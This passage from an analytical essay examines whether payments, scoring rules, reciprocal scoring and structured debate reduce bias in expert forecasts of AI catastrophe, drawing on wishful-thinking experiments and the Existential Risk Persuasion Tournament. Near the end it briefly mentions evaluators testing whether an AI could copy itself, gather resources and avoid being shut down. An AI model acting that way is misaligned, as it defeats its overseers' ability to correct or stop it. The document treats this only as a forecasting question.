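The larger bonus didn't significantly reduce average wishful thinking in any of the four experiments, although it was up to 200 times the smaller one. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with £8. People offered the larger bonus took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but the patch had already vanished, so more thought couldn't give them a clearer view of it.

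In the dot experiment, people could look at the dots for up to 40 seconds, so they could find the right answer with effort. About 53% said they never counted the dots, and the larger bonus didn't reduce their bias. Another 38% sometimes counted, and their bias fell significantly when the bonus was larger. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never did, and they had little bias for the larger bonus to reduce.

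Engelmann and colleagues conclude that paying people for accuracy reduces wishful thinking only when extra effort can make the evidence clearer. This is plausible, but less well supported than the effect of ambiguity. People chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also made them respond to money.

These results also count against the simple belief model used earlier, in which a bigger payment always means a smaller bias. The researchers began with a similar model, then proposed another in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence. In this model, payment reduces bias only if it leads people to evidence that leaves less room for self-deception. Raising the threatened loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their bias, which is also consistent with the new model.

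Fear seems to have been an important cause of the wishful thinking. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, half began with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the others began with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good one did. Both groups could earn the same amounts. People facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while people facing gains were slightly pessimistic. If AI professionals are similar, dread of a catastrophe may distort their forecasts more than hope that their shares will rise. That dread would tend to lower the risk forecasts of both safety researchers and engineers, so it wouldn't explain why the two groups disagree.

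### Very large payments

Even £10 may be too little to overcome a bias. Other research that Engelmann and colleagues review is mixed. Rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their team, but in another study payment reduced people's self-serving memory errors.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tried much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023). They gave more than 1,200 students in Nairobi problems that often mislead people, and offered some of them a bonus worth more than a month's income. Some problems tested whether people neglect how common something is when they judge a particular case. Others tested numerical anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own answer towards it. Students offered the largest bonus took about 40% longer, but did only slightly better or no better.

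The students had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, so this isn't evidence about motivated reasoning. It does show that people can try much harder and still make the same mistake if they don't know what they are doing wrong. An engineer who sincerely wants to be accurate could have the same difficulty correcting a bias she hasn't noticed.

### Guessing the scorer's answer

Paying for accuracy can also replace one kind of insincere answer with another. Suppose a Republican thinks the government hides the true unemployment rate, and researchers offer her money for the correct figure. She can earn it by giving the official figure, which she doesn't believe. The gap between the parties' answers would shrink, but only because both had guessed which answer the researchers would count as correct.

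This is a serious objection to the experiments on partisan facts. It is weaker against the inflation experiment, because nobody knew the answer when people made their forecasts. But the payment still depended on an official statistic, so someone who expected prices to rise by 8% and the government to report 3% would have earned the most by forecasting 3%. Rholes and Wabitsch offer some evidence that this isn't the main explanation. In related experiments that they ran with other researchers, forecasts with an accuracy incentive fitted people's spending decisions better than forecasts without one. If people had only been guessing the government's number, there would be no obvious reason for their forecasts to fit their spending better.

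The objection hardly applies to the dots, which anyone could count. Questions about AI fall in between. People would probably agree on whether an accident had killed 50 people, but a judge would have to decide whether AI had caused it. An engineer who expects the judge to blame AI unfairly has reason to raise her paid forecast, and one who expects companies to hide AI's role has reason to lower hers. Researchers could reduce the problem by naming the judge in advance, and by asking people separately what they think will happen and what they think the judge will decide.

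### What could carry over to AI risk

A bonus of a few dollars is tiny compared with an engineer's salary and shares, but whether it changes her forecast depends on why the forecast is low. In an anonymous survey, her answer can't affect the value of her shares, and the experiments on partisans suggest that a modest sum is often enough to outweigh loyalty. If she gives the forecast under her own name, an alarming number might annoy her employer, and she probably wouldn't risk that to avoid an average loss of $3.60.

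If she has deceived herself, the size of the bonus may matter less than whether effort can clear up the question. Some questions about AI resemble the dots. An engineer forecasting how many serious incidents AI companies will disclose next year can count last year's and check whether the number is growing. Money might well persuade her to do this, but in the inflation survey, four fifths of the people with an incentive never left the page to look anything up.

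A forecaster who works harder on estimating the chance of catastrophe by 2100 will find more arguments, but no data that settle which of them are right, and she can still judge the unwelcome ones more harshly. Paying for accuracy should therefore narrow disagreements about next year's AI incidents more than disagreements about extinction, even if she could be paid for a forecast that resolves in 2100.

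## Why long-range and catastrophic forecasts are hard to reward

Suppose researchers offer an engineer money for an accurate forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. She has to wait about 74 years to be paid, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive to receive the money. Scoring rules also give nearly the same score to different small probabilities. If the researchers make the forecasting a contest so that it is more exciting, she may care more about winning than about being accurate.

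### Payments that come late or never

At a discount of 5% a year, a dollar in 2100 is worth 1/1.05⁷⁴ dollars in 2026, or about 2.7 cents. In the belief model used earlier, the engineer stated 4% when the evidence supported 10%, and an accuracy payment of *a* = 2 raised her answer to 8%. If the payment comes in 2100, it is worth only 2 × 0.027 = 0.054 to her now, and

r = 0.10 − 0.12 / (2 × 1.054) = 0.043

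So she states 4.3%. For her to state 8%, the researchers would have to promise 37 times as much, and she would have to believe that someone would still keep the promise in 2100.

If the question is about extinction, a payment makes her answer worse. She is paid only if humanity survives, so she can ignore the case where a low forecast is wrong. Under the Brier score, her penalty if humanity survives is r², which is smallest when she states zero. In the model, a payment at its full value of *a* = 2 lowers her stated forecast from 4% to 1.4%. When the delay discounts the payment to 0.054, the distortion is smaller and she states 3.8%.

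Slow feedback may also affect forecasters who don't care about the money. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that people make bolder forecasts and rely more on their theories when they won't soon learn how accurate they were.

The Brier score's light penalty for small errors matters more when events are rare. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the $1,000 payment scheme described earlier, this costs her only 8 cents on average. She also has a 99% chance of scoring better than someone who correctly said 1%.

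Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If researchers again multiply the score by $1,000, she loses about $14 on average by saying 0.1% instead of 1%. Logarithmic penalties are generally larger, but the rule is about 60 times as sensitive to this error even after adjusting for that. Someone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. This helps with rare accidents, but not with extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

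### Impatience and early answers

Many questions about AI can resolve early in only one direction. For example, "Will an AI accident kill 50 people by 2050?" resolves as yes soon after such an accident, but cannot resolve as no until 2050. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this asymmetry rewards exaggeration if a platform scores forecasters who prefer earlier rewards as soon as the answer is known.

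A proper scoring rule can still reward an impatient forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. For example, if Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three series against Bob, she could win the series in the second game, but Bob can't win it until the third. The forecaster gets her score sooner if Alice wins in the second game, so she cares more about her score in that case. The forecaster therefore does best by overstating Alice's chances of winning the series.

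The size of the exaggeration is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the probability she believes, and suppose a reward at the time of a "yes" is worth *w* times as much to her as the same reward at the time of a "no". Her best answer under the Brier score is

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Suppose she gives an accident a 10% chance and thinks that if it happens, it will happen in a year. If it doesn't happen, the question stays open for 20 years. At a 5% annual discount rate, *w* is 1.05¹⁹, or 2.53, and she does best by reporting 22%. Impatience therefore raises her forecasts of accidents she would survive, but she lowers her forecasts of extinction because she couldn't collect the reward if it happened.

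Forecasts of dates shift in the same way. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years should give it a 50% chance of coming in the first ten. But if she discounts future rewards continuously at 5% a year, her best answer under a standard scoring rule for dates is 62%.

Hoga and Lehmann examined whether real forecasters do this by studying Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 asked about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before his term ended.

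When forecasters said 25%, fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time, but events that could happen early happened only 17.1% of the time. This difference could have arisen because fixed-date questions were more often about elections, or because different people might have chosen to answer them. The researchers therefore balanced the topics and compared each of 202 active forecasters' answers on the two sets of questions, and the difference remained. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if the event could happen early.

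This is good evidence that forecasts of such events are too high, but impatience may not be the main cause. The formula above also holds for Metaculus's logarithmic score, and going from 70% to 79% requires a *w* of about 1.6, which means valuing points now about 60% more than points at the deadline. Yet the median forecast covered only 118 days, and at a 5% yearly discount, *w* over that period would be less than 1.02. Forecasters may be extremely impatient about points, but they may also expect too many dramatic events.

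Hoga and Lehmann reply that a liking for drama wouldn't explain why forecasts tended to be too low on questions that could only resolve early as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup. Their theory predicts those low forecasts. However, there were only 197 such questions, mostly about competitions, and the pattern was less clear.

Their preferred remedy is to ask whether an event will have happened by a fixed date, and to score everyone on that date. This removes the advantage of an early "yes", but it brings back the delay, since nobody would be paid for a forecast about 2100 until 2100. They also consider having platforms increase later rewards to offset the discount, or correct the forecasts afterwards, but platforms would need to know how impatient forecasters are. A third alternative is to stop offering rewards, but forecasters would still gain a reputation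 from an early success.

### Chasing points and prizes

Some forecasters openly want points. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, quote a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. He expected to earn a lot of points if it did, while the question could resolve as "no" only years later, when, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

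Even a patient forecaster could gain by exaggerating on Good Judgment Open and similar platforms, because they multiplied each person's score by the share of the question's lifetime in which that person had a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, on a question that otherwise stays open for a year. If the event happens, the question closes after those two weeks, and a low forecast counts fully against the forecaster. If it doesn't, a high forecast in those weeks is only a small part of her score for the year. She therefore maximizes her expected score by starting at 74% instead of 10%. Sempere and Lawsen don't think most forecasters exploit this deliberately, but people could learn the habit from their scores.

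Prizes for rank also distort forecasts. Suppose 100 people all think a disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and the best score wins the whole prize. If 99 of them say 2%, the last can say 1% and have a 98% chance of winning. Accuracy matters more in contests with more questions, but Sempere and Lawsen found that distortion could still help. They simulated a contest with five questions, 30 competitors and one additional player who knew the true probabilities. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest and 17.3% if she distorted two answers. With more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped her much less.

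Better contests are hard to design. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions (2021)* shows that some scoring methods reward honesty only if forecasters treat one another's answers as uninformative, and otherwise reward misreporting.

Rank still matters to forecasters. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the leaderboard for each set of questions ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen report that the company behind the site recruited superforecasters from its top 2%, so the title was a reward for ranking high.

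Competing for accuracy prizes can also discourage forecasters from sharing information, which may make it harder to give everyone the same facts. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for him not to share. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

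### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait by paying forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is. The organisers can pay the forecasters within days, even if the question is about 2100.

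A forecaster who expects the other group to study the question carefully and answer honestly does best by doing the same. But other strategies can also be stable. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could do hours of modelling and all say 500 million, but they would win just as much if they all said zero without doing any work.

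Karger, Monrad and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if all forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. The second condition seems unrealistic for AI risk, where the two groups mentioned earlier gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

Reciprocal scoring works well on ordinary questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)* describes the first experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, in which 1,284 people recruited online each did ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to be paid for predicting superforecasters' answers, paid for predicting the real outcomes, or not paid for accuracy. People who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those who predicted outcomes, spent as much time on the questions, and consulted as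 many sources. Both groups were more accurate than those not paid for accuracy. But superforecasters were likely to be right on these questions.

In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their answers converged, and the researchers think the resulting recommendations still look sound in hindsight. But the method rewards people for converging, so agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that agreement can come from shared misconceptions.

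Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it gives both groups a similar mix of people and therefore similar biases. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the median in both groups is 4%. The organisers pay each person $500 minus $10 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between her answer and the other group's median. Someone who says 4% earns $500, while someone who gives the answer the evidence supports, 10%, earns $140.

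The belief model shows what this does to individuals. With a payment of *a* = 2 that arrives immediately, and another group whose median is *m*, the stated forecast becomes

r = (cq + am − b/2) / (c + a)

| Forecaster | No payment | Other group's median is 10% | Other group's median is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with a stake in a low number | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Person with no stake | 10% | 10% | 6% |

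Reciprocal scoring corrects most of the engineer's bias if she is unusual in leaning low. If nearly everyone leans low, it leaves her bias in place and pulls an unbiased forecaster towards their low forecasts.

To address the worry that fellow forecasters may be biased, Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose that organisers choose people with strong records, whom others will expect to be accurate. This is reasonable for questions similar to those the forecasters have already answered well. But those are short-range questions, so a strong record doesn't show that someone is unbiased about catastrophe by 2100.

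Reciprocal scoring can also make people ignore what they alone know. An engineer who has seen an unreleased system behave dangerously can expect to score better by leaving this out of her forecast if the other team is unlikely to know about it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some information, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But this doesn't help with company secrets that nobody on the other team could find.

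Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk show why skill at predicting other people's answers is hard to interpret. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the best fifth said 1.1% and the worst fifth said 32%.

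The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments and had good reasons to reject them. But someone with a typical view can predict others well just by assuming they agree with her, which wouldn't work for someone who thinks extinction has a 32% chance. If most forecasters gave low estimates, those who did so would look like the best judges of what others think even if they didn't understand the opposing arguments any better.

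### Scoring people on nearer events

Researchers could also score forecasts of events in the next few years that are supposed to indicate whether a later catastrophe is likely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose organising such questions in a conditional tree. In their example, the questions are, in order, whether AI will pass a demanding test of software engineering by 2030, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event for every combination of answers to the earlier questions.

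An early question is good if its answer would change people's forecasts of the catastrophe. The researchers measure this by taking the difference between the average forecast if the early event happens and the average if it doesn't, then dividing it by how much forecasters disagree in each case. A question unrelated to the catastrophe, such as whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, would score close to zero.

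The method rewards accuracy about the early events, but not about how they relate to catastrophe. Suppose an engineer and a safety researcher both give AI a 50% chance of passing the test. The engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if it passes and 1% if it fails, which gives 3% overall. The safety researcher says 30% and 10%, which gives 20%. They earn the same score in 2030 whether or not AI passes, and their disagreement about catastrophe remains unscored until 2070.

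A shared bias can also affect the choice of questions. If everyone wrongly believes that the test is a good sign of danger, their agreement about what it means will make the question look informative. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that organisers cannot objectively verify that people choose good indicators, and that nobody yet knows how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy.

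### Leaving the answer to a later panel

Some questions about AI have a deadline but no clear answer when it arrives. For its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked people to predict what percentage of panellists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. This rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's judgment, which may differ from AI's actual progress.

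The original report didn't distinguish between the two. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this was a mistake and credited another user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting it. The report's footnote described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

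titotal showed with invented numbers why these questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks that most panellists will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. She should then give a 36% chance that most will choose it, since 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

Forecasting the percentage of panellists who will choose "rapid" requires a different calculation. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. That gives about 21 people, or 37%. (titotal gives 35%.) Her answer is 14 points above her own probability of rapid progress, mainly because she expects some panellists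 to choose "rapid" even if it isn't. If panellists lean towards one answer because of their own stakes, this method rewards her for including their bias in her forecast.

Some respondents probably answered the wrong question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

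The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but defended its approach. Its researchers wanted a question they could score even if people disagreed in 2030 about which scenario had happened. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of an expert called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say gives a more useful answer that researchers can reward for accuracy. Karger also said that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal called this a fair point, since the dispute concerned only one of 18 questions, but considered that one a key question about AI progress.

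A prediction about the panel doesn't reveal what Bob believes. If he says that half the panel will choose "rapid", he may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will recognise it, or he may think that panellists will answer at random. titotal suggested asking people for the probability of rapid progress and, separately, how they expect the panel to answer. Researchers could pay only for the second answer, so people could still misreport the first without losing money. But if an engineer gave rapid progress a 5% chance and predicted that 60% of the panel would choose it, she would have to explain why she expected the panel to be so wrong.

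## What happens when forecasters are given the same facts and arguments

Even when researchers can't pay an engineer for accuracy, as with a forecast about 2100, they can show her the same evidence as everyone else and ask her to discuss it with people who disagree. If nobody is biased, their forecasts may move closer together, but they can also move further apart, as in the earlier example of the engineer and the outsider.

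The effect is larger for the two groups who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. The table shows how their forecasts should change if alarming incidents are independent and each one again triples everyone's odds.

| Shared evidence | Concerned group | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| One alarming incident | 42.9% | 0.36% | 42.5 |
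| Five alarming incidents | 98.4% | 22.6% | 75.8 |
| Ten alarming incidents | 99.99% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| One equally strong piece of good news | 7.7% | 0.04% | 7.7 |

In every row, the concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptics' odds, because multiplying two numbers by three doesn't change their ratio. The gap in percentage points grows for a long time before it closes. Good news shrinks it immediately, even though the sceptics have moved away from the concerned group's view. So a shrinking gap doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded.

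Discussion also shows people that other informed people disagree with them, which is itself evidence. If a sceptic thinks the concerned group is as careful and knowledgeable as she is, their 20% forecast suggests that she has missed something, and she should raise her own. If she stays at 0.12%, she must think their judgment is very weak evidence. She may have good reasons, or she may distrust them because she dislikes their conclusion. Failing to converge after months of discussion is therefore more suspicious than failing to converge after one incident, but it still has innocent explanations.

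### Facts that inform and numbers that pull

Forecasters sometimes change their answers when researchers show them information that isn't about the question. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute gave an example of a helpful number in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer was about one in 50,000.

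The same technique had a much stranger effect on forecasts of AI risk. Karger and his colleagues asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. After the same people were shown the odds of eight to ten rare events, their median answer fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

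Some of this change may have been an improvement. Karger thinks that most people have little sense of the difference between 2% and one in 300,000, because they rarely think about events that unlikely. He recalled that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction and put the chance at perhaps 15%. Someone who says 2% but means "almost certainly not" could state her belief more accurately after seeing some smaller numbers.

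But the frequency of lightning deaths is not evidence about AI. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as the least likely event listed. If so, the researchers determined those people's numerical answers by choosing which odds to list. This effect, called numerical anchoring, can make forecasters agree without making them more accurate. For example, if an engineer whose estimate was 2% and a safety researcher whose estimate was 20% both answered one in 30 million after seeing the list, they would agree without having learned anything about AI.

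Researchers could test for this by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups. Numbers unrelated to AI shouldn't change forecasts of AI risk, so a difference between the groups would measure the list's effect. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried its list on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew whether it would influence their forecasts.

Descriptions in words may influence forecasters in a similar way. In November 2025, a critic objected to the institute's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could write a song as good as a record label's. Panellists had no option for less progress, so the critic thought the question made very fast progress look like the minimum. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose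 the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The objection is plausible, but it doesn't show that the wording changed anyone's forecast. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign panellists to different scenarios. Wording can certainly affect experts' forecasts. The AI Impacts researchers were surprised to find that AI researchers gave different answers about when machines could do all tasks and when they could do all occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks.

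### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to make experts and superforecasters argue about AI risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change took part over four months in 2022. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on each person's engagement and accuracy.

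Participants first gave their forecasts privately. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the final stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and those whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful won cash prizes.

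The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For extinction by 2100, they asked people for their own forecasts without paying for accuracy, and separately paid them to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. The published extinction forecasts are mainly the unpaid ones. The tournament therefore shows the effect of sharing arguments, but not of combining that with payment for accurate extinction forecasts.

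The table gives the forecasts that Karger reported to Rodriguez and Harris. The experts in each row are specialists in that row's subject, where there were any.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, first forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |
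| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| An asteroid or other natural cause outside human control causes extinction | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. This could have happened without persuasion. Good news that halved everyone's estimates would have taken the experts to 3.1% and the superforecasters to 0.25%, leaving a gap of about 2.8 points. Karger, who called persuasion "largely a wash", said the experts may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The change was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent of one another, which is doubtful because the forecasters were discussing them.

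There was also no comparison group that made forecasts for four months without discussing them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news or of thinking about the question for longer.

Dropout makes the change even harder to interpret, because many more experts than superforecasters left before the end. Suppose five experts put the chance of extinction at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 6%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger thinks dropout is a big problem for measuring how much people were persuaded. He worries less about its effect on the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed their answers little and he thinks those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either.

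The organisers also didn't draw either group at random. About 500 people applied, some through the researchers' professional networks, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger acknowledges that the experts were younger than most people would expect, and that some had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. But the most worried experts may not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they had declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't serious. If the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters both stayed away, the tournament understated how much the two groups disagree.

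### Why so few people changed their minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later proposed an explanation that resembles motivated reasoning. They argue that the lack of movement in forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal Bayesians, but is less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did this more freely when there was less risk of the outcome embarrassing them.

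Karger and colleagues report two findings that fit this explanation. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Honest disagreement could also produce the first finding. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 10% a year, and another expects 20%. The second forecast is 19% higher than the first after two years, and nearly 900 times as high by 2100, 78 years after the tournament. A small difference about the next few years can therefore become a very large one about the end of the century, even if nobody is biased. Similarly, Karger said in the interview that it is hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near its beginning.

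The second finding could be an effect of selection into jobs, since someone whose colleagues are mostly worried about AI may reasonably expect other people to be worried too. If sceptics were just as selective in their reading, it would be harder to see in their forecasts, because a sceptic who starts at 0.4% has almost no room to go lower, while a worried person can exaggerate from 10% to 40%.

Even if participants looked for confirming evidence, they didn't necessarily want their forecasts to be true. A safety researcher can show confirmation bias about a catastrophe she dreads. To establish that her bias was motivated, researchers would have to show that she searched more selectively because of what she stood to gain, and the tournament didn't vary what anyone stood to gain.

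Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* offers a more charitable reading of the participants, in which the probabilities were so low that it wasn't worth distorting an answer to gain a little money or credibility. The tournament therefore mostly asked people with good records for their honest opinion. Humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the argument either, because it has a probability of 97% under the experts' 3% forecast and 99.6% under a forecast of 0.4%. Someone who thought each forecast equally likely to be right should then give the lower one a 50.7% chance. But such weak incentives remove a reason to check one's own reasoning as well as a reason to answer dishonestly, so this reading is compatible with the organisers' explanation.

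Experts and superforecasters agreed almost perfectly about the risk of natural extinction, which suggests that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger, or superforecasters dismiss every one. But for asteroids, both groups could start from the same record of impacts going back millions of years. They disagreed widely about risks that have no such record. Bias could explain this, since ambiguous evidence leaves room for it, but unbiased people with different assumptions would also disagree most about those risks.

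By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. A forecaster's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risk. So the early results give no reason to think that careless forecasters were mostly on one side of the argument.

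Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. If the experts' careers had made them exaggerate AI's near-term capabilities, they should have expected too much progress.

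Yet experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 for superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect technology to advance quickly, which held for AI but not for hydrogen.

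### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

One complaint about the tournament was that it covered too many subjects for people to discuss any of them properly. Karger thought some of the conversations were excellent and others were like children arguing about something they didn't understand. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran a smaller project about AI alone, which it called an adversarial collaboration, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and tried to find out exactly why they disagreed.

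The Forecasting Research Institute defined a collapse as unrecoverable if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the human population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even this small change may have had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

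Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result, since the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

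Instead, they disagreed about what would follow. The institute identifies four main points:

- how long it will take for AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first of these showed a large difference in timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Many sceptics seem to have expected serious harm from AI eventually, but not in this century.

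The two groups based these forecasts on different ideas about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. Neither starting point is obviously unreasonable, and no single fact about AI could refute either.

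People may also choose a starting point that supports the conclusion they want. The institute mentions motivated thinking as one possible reason why the groups converged so little, but it didn't test this. The project didn't measure what participants stood to gain, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. The concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and from the wider effective altruism community. The project is good evidence that strong disagreements about AI can persist through a long, serious discussion, but with only 22 participants, chosen in this way, we can't infer much about how a typical engineer would respond to one.

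### Looking for facts that would matter

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Like the early questions in the conditional tree, these had to resolve long before 2100, usually by 2030.

One of the best questions was whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, on average, weighted by the probability of each answer.

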